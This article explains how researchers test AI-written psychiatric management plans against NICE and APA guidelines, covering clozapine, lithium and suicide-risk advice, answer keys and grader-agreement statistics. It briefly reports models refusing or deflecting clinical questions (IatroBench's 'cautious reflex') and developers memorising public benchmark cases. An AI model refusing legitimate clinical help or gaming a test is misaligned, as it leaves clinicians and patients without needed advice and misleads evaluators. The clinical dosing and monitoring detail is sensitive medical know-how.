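# AI-written psychiatric management plans judged against NICE and APA guidelines: adherence and safety

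## Psychiatric management plans and the NICE and APA guidelines

A psychiatric management plan sets out the next steps for a patient after an assessment. It covers any risk of suicide or harm, the medication or psychological therapy to begin, referrals, the blood tests to order, the side effects to watch for, and the date of the next appointment. Psychiatrists, GPs and mental health nurses write these plans every day. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write one in seconds from a short description of the patient, and researchers have begun to check how good these plans are.

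Mostly they check against clinical guidelines, which are published recommendations for treating a given condition. Two publishers matter most here. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the public body that issues clinical guidelines for England. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) is the professional society of psychiatrists in the United States. (The American Psychological Association has the same initials and published a depression guideline of its own in 2019, so "the APA guideline" in a paper's methods section deserves a second look.)

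### An ordinary case of depression

A vignette is a short written patient case used as a test question. For example, a researcher might describe a 24-year-old woman who sees her GP. She lost her job two months ago and has since slept badly, felt low most days and stopped seeing friends. She scores 12 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. She has never been treated for depression and takes no medicines. The researcher would then add a request for a management plan.

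The plan should start with risk. NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022) advises clinicians always to ask people with depression directly about suicidal thoughts and intent. If there is a risk, the GP should find out whether she has enough support and knows where to get help. If she presents considerable immediate danger to herself or others, the GP should refer her urgently to specialist mental health services. The GP should also ask about past periods of elevated mood, because her depression may be part of bipolar disorder, which calls for different drugs.

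NICE classes depression with a PHQ-9 score below 16 as "less severe" and puts guided self-help first among the treatments for it. The patient works through structured materials, usually based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), with six to eight sessions of support from a trained practitioner. She may prefer another treatment, or none. If she chooses an antidepressant, the plan also needs to include the dose, the likely side effects, the possibility of withdrawal symptoms, the expected length of treatment, which may run to at least six months after she recovers, and a review one week after she starts. Most people can wait two weeks for that review, but NICE sets the shorter interval for patients aged 18 to 25 because suicidal thoughts may become more common early in treatment.

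Whichever treatment she chooses, somebody should check whether it is working two to four weeks after she starts. If she has not responded at all after four weeks on a proper dose of medication, or after four to six weeks of therapy, the clinician looks for a reason, such as missed tablets, missed sessions or worsening money problems, before changing the treatment.

A plan for this patient can contain an error of commission, such as a drug that is wrong for her, or an error of omission, such as leaving out the one-week review. Omissions are harder to spot when reading the plan, because every sentence in it may be correct.

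### How a language model produces the plan

A language model is a very large mathematical function that its developers first adjust to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large collection of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer. When a researcher enters the vignette, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the plan is complete. Many recent models generate lengthy working before the plan, and some can search the web. The model has no copy of the guideline unless it finds one through a search or somebody pastes it in. Otherwise, any NICE advice it reproduces comes from patterns in its training text, which probably also included superseded editions and American textbooks. A plan can therefore mix British and American advice without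 showing which is which. Because the selection usually involves some chance, the same vignette can also produce different plans.

### How NICE and the APA make recommendations

NICE appoints a committee for each guideline. Analysts search for studies on an agreed list of questions, health economists estimate each treatment's benefits relative to its cost, the committee turns the results into recommendations, and outside organisations comment on a draft. The members listed in the minutes of NICE's *Severe and Enduring Mental Illness Committee meeting* (2026) include nurses, a clinical psychologist, a pharmacist, a child psychiatrist and two lay people, and a urologist chairs the committee. The pharmacist had accepted a consultancy fee from Bristol Myers Squibb, and so must withdraw whenever the committee discusses xanomeline and trospium, a drug combination for schizophrenia on which the company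 had sought advice.

The journal article *NICE v. SIGN on psychosis and schizophrenia* answers an accusation that NICE's psychosis guideline is biased. Mark Taylor, who had co-chaired Scotland's 2013 schizophrenia guideline, and Udayanga Perera had argued that NICE favoured psychosocial treatments, particularly CBT and arts therapies, and was biased against drugs. The Scottish and English groups worked on the same condition in the same years, so guidelines can evidently diverge for reasons other than new data. Sometimes guideline committees have no data at all. NICE found no evidence on consent and confidentiality after self-harm, so its committee based its advice on its knowledge of current practice and on existing guidance.

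NICE signals the strength of a recommendation through its verbs. "Offer" marks a strong recommendation, where the committee is confident that the treatment does most people more good than harm. "Consider" marks a weaker one, where the choice depends more on the individual. NICE rarely uses "must" or "must not", reserving them for legal duties and very serious consequences. Under the bipolar guideline, for example, a clinician must not start valproate, a mood stabiliser that can harm an unborn child, in anyone under 55 unless two specialists independently document that nothing else is effective or tolerated, or that the reproductive risks do not apply.

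A writing group developed the APA's 2020 schizophrenia guideline from a systematic review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, took comments on a draft, and gave each of the 24 statements a number and a letter. A 1 means that the APA "recommends" the step because the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and a 2 means that it "suggests" the step because the balance is harder to judge. The letters A, B and C stand for high, moderate and low confidence in the research. The APA's older depression guideline uses a different scale, from I (substantial clinical confidence) to III (a matter of individual circumstances). A grader who awards one point per recommendation ignores these ratings and gives "consider arts therapies" the same weight as "offer clozapine".

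### When a clinician departs from a guideline

Every NICE guideline states that professionals are expected to take it fully into account, alongside the patient's needs, preferences and values. Following it is not mandatory, and the clinician remains responsible for making a decision that suits the patient. The APA likewise states that its guidelines are not a standard of medical care. A psychiatrist may therefore depart from either organisation's guidelines but should have a reason, and it is wise to record it because coroners, courts and inquiries compare the care with the guideline after a death. The Lampard Inquiry, which is examining the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex, has included NICE's self-harm and bipolar guidelines in its published documents.

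A plan that seems to depart from a guideline often follows it, because the patient's choice is part of the recommendation. NICE advises against routinely offering an antidepressant as the first treatment for less severe depression, but allows it when that is the person's informed preference. If the 24-year-old in the vignette above has read about the options and wants an antidepressant, prescribing one follows the guideline. The vignette doesn't include her preference, so the best plan would set out the options and leave the choice open, though this looks less decisive than "start sertraline".

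### First treatment for milder depression

For less severe depression, NICE ranks eleven treatments by its assessment of their clinical benefit, cost and practicality. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the antidepressants usually tried first, rank ninth, below group exercise and group mindfulness. For more severe depression, individual CBT combined with an antidepressant ranks first, and guided self-help falls to ninth of ten.

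The APA's 2010 depression guideline recommends drugs more readily than NICE does. It gives its highest grade of confidence to an antidepressant as an initial choice for mild to moderate major depression, and the same grade to psychotherapy alone. A plan for the 24-year-old that reads "sertraline 50 mg daily, review in two weeks" is therefore sound by the APA's advice on first treatment. Under NICE's guideline it has two faults, because the drug comes first with no sign that she asked for it and the review comes a week late for her age. A plan that offers only guided self-help follows NICE closely, but arguably falls short of the drug or proper course of psychotherapy that the APA intended.

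A PHQ-9 score of 12 is "moderate" on the questionnaire's customary bands. NICE puts moderate depression in its "more severe" group, but sets the threshold for that group at 16. A model or grader that goes by the word "moderate" will therefore use the wrong treatment list, which has CBT plus an antidepressant at the top, while one that goes by the score will choose guided self-help. NICE treats the score only as an indicator, since severity also depends on how long the illness has lasted and how far it disrupts the person's life. However, if a vignette gives little information besides the score, a grader has to rely mostly on the score.

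### Schizophrenia and the criteria for clozapine

NICE's guideline on psychosis and schizophrenia in adults (CG178) asks for much more than a well-chosen drug and a follow-up date. Before a patient starts an antipsychotic, NICE says clinicians should measure weight, waist, pulse, blood pressure, blood glucose, blood fats and prolactin (a hormone that some of these drugs raise), and assess movement, diet and physical activity. They should then measure weight weekly for six weeks, at 12 weeks, at a year and annually after that. Each drug should be tried for four to six weeks at its best dose. Clinicians should not start regular treatment with two antipsychotics at once, except for short periods such as a changeover. They should also offer CBT to everyone with the diagnosis, and a family intervention of at least ten sessions to families in close contact with the patient.

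Doctors prescribe clozapine when other antipsychotics have failed, and it helps some of these patients. It can also cause a severe fall in neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and a patient without them can die of an ordinary infection. Patients therefore have regular blood counts, weekly at first and less often later, and the prescriber stops the drug if the count drops too far. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration ended the compulsory programme that had tied dispensing to blood results, though it still advises the tests. The declarations in NICE's committee minutes also list 2025 consensus guidelines on neutrophil monitoring from an international panel. No change so far makes it acceptable for a plan to start clozapine without mentioning blood tests. The plan should also cover smoking, because cutting down on cigarettes changes how the body breaks down clozapine,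 and the dose may need adjusting.

NICE recommends offering clozapine when schizophrenia has not responded adequately to at least two different antipsychotics, given one after the other at adequate doses, at least one of which was a newer, "second-generation" drug other than clozapine. Before offering it, the clinician should review the diagnosis, confirm that the patient took the earlier drugs, and look for other explanations for the poor response, such as alcohol or drug use. The APA also recommends clozapine for treatment-resistant schizophrenia (1B), and for patients whose risk of suicide remains substantial despite other treatments (1B). It only suggests the drug when the risk of aggressive behaviour remains substantial despite other treatments (2C).

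A man with schizophrenia might have tried one antipsychotic and hear fewer voices than before, but have attempted suicide twice in the past year despite treatment. The APA guideline firmly recommends starting clozapine in this case, but he does not yet meet the criterion for it in NICE guideline CG178.

The guidelines also differ on talking treatments. The APA suggests supportive psychotherapy for people with schizophrenia, and social skills training for those who want better social functioning (both rated 2C). NICE advises against offering either routinely, although it makes some allowance for patients' preferences about supportive psychotherapy, especially where better treatments are unavailable locally. A plan that recommends social skills training can therefore score higher against the APA guideline than against NICE's.

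### Rating the risk of suicide

Clinicians commonly end an assessment by labelling suicide risk as low, medium or high. NICE's *Self-harm* (2022) advises against using such categories, or any risk scale, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or is discharged. The guideline is about people who have harmed themselves, which the 24-year-old has not, but it also bears on her plan because NICE's depression guideline refers clinicians to it for further advice on risk assessment.

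NICE asks mental health professionals to write a risk formulation, rather than assign a risk label, as part of a full psychosocial assessment at the earliest opportunity after an episode of self-harm. A formulation is an account of why the person is in danger and what might change that. The assessment covers past events, current circumstances that could change, upcoming events such as a court date or an anniversary, and protective factors. The clinician and patient then draw up a care plan together. If the patient self-harms often, or treatment has not worked, the care plan should include a safety plan that the patient helps to write and agrees to. GPs should prioritise referral to mental health professionals when the patient's distress is rising or stays high, self-harm is becoming more frequent or more serious, the GP is worried, or the patient asks for more help.

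By contrast, the APA's 2015 guidelines on psychiatric evaluation recommend that the clinician document an estimate of the patient's suicide risk, including the factors that influence it (1C). A careful paragraph would satisfy both bodies, because the estimate doesn't have to be "low", "moderate" or "high". But "moderate risk" is the natural shorthand for an estimate, and a plan that contains it looks complete to an American grader and out of date to a British one.

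NICE still expects clinicians to judge danger. Its depression guideline calls for urgent referral when a patient is at considerable immediate risk, which the clinician has to assess. But the decision should be based on the patient's circumstances, not on a risk category alone. "She has picked a date and has the tablets at home, so refer tonight" explains the decision and gives the next clinician much more to work with than "High risk, therefore admit".

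### Bipolar disorder, and the age of the guidelines

The APA has no current guideline on bipolar disorder to use in the comparison. Its last full edition came out in 2002, with a short supplement in 2005, and the APA warns that guidelines more than five years old can no longer be assumed to be current. A grader who wants a recent American standard has to use one from another body, such as the joint guideline that the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Department of Defense issued in 2023.

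NICE's *Bipolar disorder* (2014), or CG185, recommends the antipsychotic haloperidol, olanzapine, quetiapine or risperidone for mania in a patient who takes no antipsychotic or mood stabiliser. For moderate or severe bipolar depression in a patient on no drug for the disorder, it recommends either quetiapine alone or olanzapine with fluoxetine. A plan that treats bipolar depression like ordinary depression, with an antidepressant alone, departs from this guideline and can trigger mania.

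*The use of lithium for bipolar disorder* (Dresti, 2026), an investigation for England's health safety investigations body, reports that national guidance still recommends lithium as the first choice for long-term treatment, although its prescribing has declined for decades. A plan that includes lithium may therefore follow the guideline more closely than much of current practice does. The plan also needs to include blood tests, because the toxic level of lithium is only slightly higher than the effective one. When doctors add lithium to an antidepressant, NICE recommends measuring the lithium level one week after the start and after every dose change, then weekly until it is stable, and checking kidney function, thyroid function and calcium at least every six months.

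The editions differ greatly in age:

| Guideline | Current edition | Later changes | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, depression in adults (NG222) | June 2022 | none listed | 4 years |
| NICE, self-harm (NG225) | September 2022 | shortened August 2024, no change to practice intended | 4 years |
| NICE, psychosis and schizophrenia (CG178) | February 2014 | minor amendments | 12 years |
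| NICE, bipolar disorder (CG185) | September 2014 | valproate rules, December 2023 and September 2025 | 12 years |
| APA, schizophrenia | 2020 | none | 6 years |
| APA, depression | 2010 | none | 16 years |
| APA, bipolar disorder | 2002 | supplement, 2005 | 24 years |

Some recommendations are older than these dates suggest. NICE prints a year after each recommendation, and the one on offering clozapine after two drugs have failed is dated 2009. In NICE's *Surveillance report 2017* (2017), the reviewers found 234 newer studies on psychosis and decided against an update. The valproate rules, by contrast, have changed, so a model trained mostly on text from before December 2023 could produce a plan that was acceptable then but that a clinician must not follow now.

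NICE is working on replacements for both of the 2014 guidelines. In February 2026, a health minister told Parliament in a written answer that NICE was updating or reviewing its guidance on bipolar disorder, psychosis and schizophrenia (Merron, 2026, *Mental Health Services*). The committee held its first meeting on 30 March 2026. NICE lists the expected publication date as "TBC" and names CG178 and CG185 among the guidelines likely to fall within the review.

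## How researchers grade an AI-written plan

To test a model against NICE or APA guidelines, researchers write vignettes, ask the model for a plan for each one, and have graders score the plans with an answer key. They then check how far the graders agreed with each other. Choices at every step can change the result considerably, so a figure like "85% adherent" is hard to interpret without the methods section.

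### From vignette to anonymous plan

The choice of vignettes probably matters most. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for late-life depression*, began with 105 questions that an older person or a family carer might ask, and kept 90. The questions they dropped included those for which their experts couldn't settle on a stable answer. This is sensible, because graders need an agreed answer to mark against, but it leaves out the patients psychiatrists disagree about.

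Selection can also make models look worse. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is a set of 60 clinical scenarios. Apart from six controls, it includes only scenarios that triggered a cautious reflex in at least four models during piloting. Gringras warns that the failure rates therefore apply to that set and not to ordinary practice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real electronic consultations, in which a doctor writes to a specialist for advice, so its cases keep the gaps and distractions of real records. It covers ten medical specialties and isn't a psychiatric test. It also tested models on 1,000 variants, made by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, and every model did worse on them.

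The prompt can also change the score. In *Assessment of Stage Two Hypertension Treatment Plans Written by Generative AI*, the researchers told each chatbot to pretend to be a physician and described the patient in one sentence, which left little detail to tailor a plan to. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt urging completeness raised the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Naming NICE in the prompt also gives the model a hint that a busy GP might not think to include.

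A limit on answer length can affect the grades. Gringras capped answers at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the questions framed as coming from doctors. It had used all its tokens in 85 of its 86 blank answers, so a grader who counted the blanks as clinical failures would mostly be measuring the effect of the cap.

The same vignette can produce different plans, so careful researchers run it more than once. A single correct answer can't distinguish a model that always gets a case right from one that gets it right three times in four. Xiao and colleagues resubmitted 30 of their questions in new conversations. The clinical advice stayed consistent on 27 of the 30 for ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5 Instant), 25 for Gemini (3.5 Flash) and 22 for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot running Seed2.0 Pro.

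The graders should then receive the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. Xiao and colleagues removed model names, timestamps and formatting that could reveal the source, and shuffled the order. Few studies test whether this works, but *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations* (Abbas, Fosker and colleagues, 2026) did. A consultant psychiatrist scored case formulations by 20 British trainees and other junior doctors and by GPT-3.5, and guessed whether each was written by a human or AI. Excluding neutral answers, the consultant identified five of the seven AI formulations but also mistook eight of the 17 human ones for AI. That is 58.3% accuracy, so the blinding worked fairly well. A management plan with bold headings and a closing offer of further help might be easier to identify as AI-written.

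### The answer key

A guideline checklist is the most direct kind of answer key. The researcher turns recommendations into items, such as "offers clozapine", and the grader looks for each one in the plan. Gringras, a physician, wrote six to eight critical actions for each scenario, and the grading protocol marks each as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. A major advantage of a checklist is that the grader must look for omissions.

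Someone has to choose the items to grade and the guideline to grade them against. Zaouali and Anes (2026), in *Evaluating the relevance of ChatGPT in responding to clinical cases*, compared GPT-4's answers on treatment-resistant schizophrenia with guidelines from the APA, NICE and the World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry. Using several guidelines works for clozapine after two drugs have failed, because the APA and NICE agree on it. They disagree about social skills training, so a grader needs a rule for which guideline to follow.

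An expert panel can produce a more detailed answer key. For NOHARM, 29 physicians helped to rate 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Each action has separate ratings for how far its benefit outweighs its harm, how much damage would result from doing it wrongly, and how much would result from leaving it out. Graders can therefore give credit for a reasonable alternative that no guideline mentions. Some psychiatric studies use a simpler key, in which experts list good and bad drugs for each vignette. Keys made by expert panels are expensive, though, and each new case requires a new round of ratings.

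Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, which gives a baseline for judging the models. Recommending nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst of the main models they tested and 2.9% for the best.

In free expert rating, graders score the quality of an answer without a checklist, usually from 1 to 5. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a study outside psychiatry, three specialists rated each plan on 15 questions, six of them about the use of guidelines, and the researchers used the median rating. This method allows for clinical judgement, but it depends on the specialists roughly agreeing on what makes a good answer.

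Psychiatrists may not agree when they grade AI answers, even with a shared rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a detailed rubric and a 90-minute calibration session, then had them rate 360 answers by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to people describing mental health problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities rated, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed especially widely on suicide and self-harm.

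Much of the disagreement came from the psychiatrists' principles. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for "boundaries" because they hardly ever included a reminder that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it enough that an answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Of the 170 answers the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2. Those 163 answers average 3, a score neither psychiatrist gave them. These were replies to distressed people, and a management plan has more concrete content to check, so graders of plans may agree better. Still, a study that reports only the mean of two or three psychiatrists' ratings could hide a similar disagreement.

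*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) took its answer key from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks and used a second language model to score how similar each response was to the key. A textbook answer is usually only one of several sound plans, and it becomes outdated as the edition ages.

A second model can also judge plans against any of the other keys, and it can grade thousands of them overnight. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in health care, finds them most dependable where the rubric concerns something observable. A model judge is better suited to checking whether a plan mentions a blood count before clozapine than whether it fits the patient. In *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, GPT-5 scored all four models lower than psychiatrists did on fitting the answer to the individual, by 0.48 to 0.80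 points, but scored three of the four higher on cultural appropriateness, one of them by more than a point. Outside psychiatry, the model judge in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* averaged 0.1 to 0.5 points above the specialists on a three-point scale. Because these gaps vary in size and direction, subtracting a constant can't correct for a judge's leniency. There is also a conflict of interest when the judge is one of the models under test, as in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit that has no answer key.

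### A dangerous plan that scores 80%

In an invented case, a 27-year-old man has schizophrenia that has not responded to two antipsychotics. He also uses cannabis and has suicidal thoughts. A language model writes a plan for him, and a grader marks it against ten items drawn from NICE's guidelines and the safety rules for clozapine.

| Checklist item | In the plan? |
|---|---|
| Review the diagnosis | Yes |
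| Confirm that he took both earlier drugs at adequate doses | Yes |
| Consider cannabis as a reason for the poor response | Yes |
| Offer clozapine | Yes |
| Measure weight, blood pressure, glucose and blood fats | Yes |
| Check the blood count before the first dose of clozapine | **No** |
| Ask about suicidal thoughts, intent and access to means | **No** |
| Offer CBT | Yes |
| Offer a family intervention | Yes |
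| Set a date for review | Yes |

The plan scores 8 out of 10, but a doctor who followed it exactly would start clozapine without knowing whether the patient had enough neutrophils, and would never ask him whether he meant to kill himself. Most readers would probably still think the plan thorough, since it includes the right drug and addresses the cannabis. A different plan could include the neutrophil count and the question about suicide, leave out CBT and the family intervention, and also score 8 out of 10. That plan would fall short of NICE's advice without putting the patient in immediate danger.

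Averaging scores over several patients makes the problem even harder to see. If the model's plans for nine other patients each score 9 out of 10, its mean score is 89%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which items are critical and reporting separately how many plans miss at least one. If the blood count and the suicide enquiry are marked as critical, this plan fails. If the other nine pass, the study reports 89% adherence but also shows that one patient in ten got a dangerous plan because it missed a critical item. Xiao and colleagues similarly reported major safety errors separately. ChatGPT's answers were clinically acceptable for 78.9% of their questions and contained a major safety error for 5.6%, while Doubao's figures were 60.0% and 16.7%. Many of the remaining answers were inadequate but not dangerous.

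Gringras gives each answer two harm scores. Omission harm runs from 0, where the person has a workable way forward, to 4, where the answer refuses to engage at all. A score of 3 means the answer points to help that the person has already said is out of reach. Commission harm runs from 0 to 3, with 3 for advice that could kill. The two kinds of harm can overlap, since "start clozapine tonight" with no blood count is both a dangerous instruction and an omission. The rubric in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) scores referral separately from safety, and marks an answer down for sending someone to a doctor needlessly or for failing to send someone who needs one.

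Graders can also weight the items. Wu and colleagues calculate precision (the share of recommended steps that are right) and recall (the share of needed steps that appear), give serious errors more weight, and combine the two measures in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Without weights, the clozapine plan would score even higher on F1 than on the checklist. All eight of its steps are right, so precision is 100%, recall is 80% and F1 is 89%. If the two missing items counted five times as much as the others, recall would drop to 8 out of 18, or 44%, and F1 to 62%. The factor of five is arbitrary, however, and with a smaller one the plan would look respectable again. A count of critical omissions is cruder but harder to dispute.

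### Whether the graders agree

Suppose that two psychiatrists each grade the same 100 plans as unsafe, borderline or safe:

| | B: unsafe | B: borderline | B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **A: borderline** | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| **A: safe** | 1 | 7 | 62 |

They give the same grade to 78 plans. But both of them call 70% of plans safe, so they would agree fairly often even if they graded at random in those proportions. Weighted kappa measures the agreement beyond chance, and treats a disagreement between "unsafe" and "safe" as worse than one between neighbouring grades:

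κ = 1 − Σ(w × O) ÷ Σ(w × E)

Here O is the proportion of plans in each cell of the table, E is the proportion expected there by chance (A's total for that grade multiplied by B's), and w is the number of steps between the two grades. In this example, the grades are one step apart for 20% of plans and two steps apart for 2%, so the top sum is 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.24. By chance, they would be one step apart for 32% and two steps apart for 14%, so the bottom sum is 0.32 × 1 + 0.14 × 2 = 0.60. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.60 = 0.60. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Some researchers square the steps, which gives larger disagreements more weight and would give a kappa of 0.68 for the same table, so a paper should state which version it uses.

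Raw agreement is most misleading when unsafe plans are rare. Suppose two psychiatrists each flag four of 100 plans as unsafe, but never the same plan. They agree on 92% of the plans, even though they disagree about every plan that either of them flagged. Kappa is about −0.04.

Graders can also agree with each other and all miss the same thing. Gringras had two physicians grade 100 answers for omissions with a general rubric, the same one that a Gemini 3 Flash judge used. Weighted kappa was 0.578 between the physicians, and 0.571 and 0.745 between each of them and the judge. By that test the model judge was as good as a colleague. But a more detailed protocol, which included the list of critical actions, found harmful omissions in 551 answers, and the judge with the general rubric had scored 477 of those (86.6%) as having none. Gringras puts this down to the rubric, which allows at most 1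 point of harm out of 4 when a refusal directs the person to usable help. Changing the grader wouldn't cure that. (Claude Opus 4.6 applied the detailed protocol and was also one of the models under test, so the 551 isn't a perfect yardstick either.)

### Fluent answers and inexpert graders

Many studies use whichever graders are available. The six reviewers of the hypertension plans included medical students as well as medical school faculty. The students worked from a published guideline. A student with a good checklist can tell whether a plan mentions a blood test, but would find it much harder to notice, unprompted, that a confidently written plan leaves the test out.

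In the opinion article *Fluency without understanding*, trainee psychiatrists Hassan and Ahmed (2026) argue that people take fluent language as a sign of competence. They cite an experiment in which users trusted a chatbot more when it phrased the same information in a more human way. They also cite work by Alaa and colleagues, in which non-experts gave high marks to medical answers that specialists found inaccurate and unsafe. Neither experiment involved psychiatric management plans, but the concern readily applies to them because psychiatry has few test results that would quickly expose a bad plan.

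Language models tend to write clearly even when they leave things out. In *Evaluating the Clinical Decision-Making Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Common Geriatric Syndromes*, five consultant geriatricians scored ChatGPT on seven vignettes and gave it 66 out of 70 for clarity but 55 for completeness. These specialists noticed what was missing, but a less expert panel might have let the clear writing raise its other scores. Hiding the plan's source from graders doesn't prevent this, because they still read the same fluent writing.

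### When the graders find no harmful plan

Zaouali and Anes tested GPT-4 on five vignettes and found that its answers mostly matched the guidelines. If none of the five plans was harmful, that would offer some reassurance, but a model that often writes harmful plans could still produce five safe ones by chance.

If the true rate of harmful plans is p, the chance that n plans in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

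p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a study finds no harmful plans, the true rate of harmful plans could still be as high as 45% if it tested 5 vignettes, 5.8% if it tested 50, and 3.0% if it tested 100 (one-sided 95% confidence limits). *ChatGPT versus expert psychiatrist in managing mixed mania* (Zaouali and Anes, 2026) used two vignettes, so even if neither plan were harmful, the limit would be 78%.

Three per cent is still high for a service that writes 1,000 plans a year, since it would allow 30 harmful ones. The formula also assumes that the vignettes are independent and resemble the patients the service will see. Running five vignettes ten times each gives 50 plans, but it doesn't bring the limit down to 5.8%, because the plans still cover only five patients. A small study can hardly ever show that a model is safe, although one bad plan is enough to show that it is dangerous.

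### How little of the evidence comes from care

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, searched for studies from November 2022 to March 2026 and included 66. Thirty-seven used vignettes or simulations, 22 ran models on records or other existing data, and seven were prospective studies, in which researchers collected new data or had people interact with a model live. Some of the seven took place in research interviews rather than clinics.

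Clinical decision support, with 14 studies, is the category closest to management planning. Thirteen used vignettes and one was a simulated training exercise, so none followed what happened when a clinician used a model's advice on a real patient. Leung and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. They also note that papers often describe their prompts incompletely, which makes it hard to tell whether a poor answer came from a weak model or a badly worded prompt.

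McLeod, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, searched more broadly and found 120 studies up to June 2025. Most were exploratory or proof-of-concept, with limited evaluation in routine psychiatric practice. The review's categories include diagnostic support (18 studies), conversational agents (15) and psychotherapy (10), but none is specifically for management plans.

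The advantage of vignettes is that every model gets the same patient and researchers can decide the right answer beforehand. But whoever writes a vignette has already done much of the clinical work by choosing which facts to include. In the clinic, somebody would first have to find out that the 27-year-old uses cannabis, and he might not say so.

### Old models in new papers

Zaouali and Anes published their schizophrenia study of GPT-4 in July 2026, more than three years after OpenAI released the model. Abbas and colleagues published theirs a month earlier, on the weaker GPT-3.5. Testing older models is fairly typical. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records from across medicine and measured the time between the release of the newest model a paper names and the paper's publication. The average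 grew from about four months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months by mid-2026.

Randomised trials, which ought to be the best evidence, tested even older models, with a median age of 21 months. The extra lag came mainly from the 62% of trials that tested a model family its developer had discontinued. Trials that named a family still in development lagged no more than other studies did, which suggests that the slowness of trials was not the main cause, though there were only 22 such trials, too few to be certain. Only half of the trials that named a model identified the version precisely enough for a reader to know what the researchers had tested.

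Published studies lag behind current models partly because of publication delay, but also because researchers often don't use the best model available when they run the test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) ranked models on a general index of capability. They found that the median paper's models trailed the leading model at the time of testing by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the full papers stated when the testing took place. They also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a clinician who reads only the abstract may judge all language models by one cheap version from two years ago.

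The newest models would probably do better on the whole, but Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim this for any particular result, because nobody has rerun the tests. A newer model might know about the 2025 change to the valproate rules, or it might write a longer plan in which the blood count is easy to miss. An old failure is therefore weak evidence that today's models fail, though they could also fail tests that older models passed.

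Researchers can rerun the test on each new model if they keep their vignettes and answer key in a reusable form. Wu and colleagues do this with a public leaderboard. They publish some of the cases and hold the rest back, in case developers train on the published ones. When they deliberately had two models memorise the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the hidden ones, so comparing the two scores would expose this kind of cheating. A psychiatric team could do the same with a few hundred vignettes, but if it wanted psychiatrists to mark the answers, it would need them again for each new model.

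## The view that language models already follow guidelines well enough to help

GPs and other non-specialists treat most people with depression, often in short appointments and without a guideline at hand. Some researchers think a language model could improve many of their plans, even if a good psychiatrist would write better ones, and that models should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. In the tests these researchers rely on, models usually recommend the treatment that guidelines put first, and do so on almost every attempt, while doctors outside psychiatry often choose something else. Wu and colleagues' tests in other specialties also support this view, since recommending nothing risked severe harm more often than following even the worst of the main models did.

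### ChatGPT and French GPs on depression

The most striking numbers come from a June 2023 test of models that are now obsolete. In *Identifying depression and its determinants upon initiating treatment*, Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a vignette about a patient with major depression who had felt sad, slept badly and had little appetite for three weeks. Its eight versions varied the patient's sex, type of job (blue-collar or white-collar) and severity of depression (mild or severe). The researchers entered each version ten times and asked whether a primary care doctor should suggest watchful waiting, psychotherapy, medication, psychotherapy with medication, or none of these. If the model chose medication, it then had to pick an antidepressant, a sedative (a drug for anxiety or sleep), both or neither.

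The vignettes and the human answers came from an older survey. Dumesnil, Cortaredona and colleagues (2012), in *General Practitioners' Choices and Their Determinants When Starting Treatment for Major Depression*, interviewed 1,249 French GPs by telephone in late 2011 and gave each of them one of the eight versions. The main results, as Levkovich and Elyoseph report them, were:

| Choice | French GPs | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
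|---|---|---|---|
| Mild depression: psychotherapy alone | 4.3% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Severe depression: psychotherapy and medication | 44.4% | 72% | 100% |
| Severe depression: medication alone | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| If medication: antidepressant alone | 17.7% | 74% | 68% |
| If medication: antidepressant and sedative | 67.4% | 26% | 32% |
| If medication: sedative alone | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |

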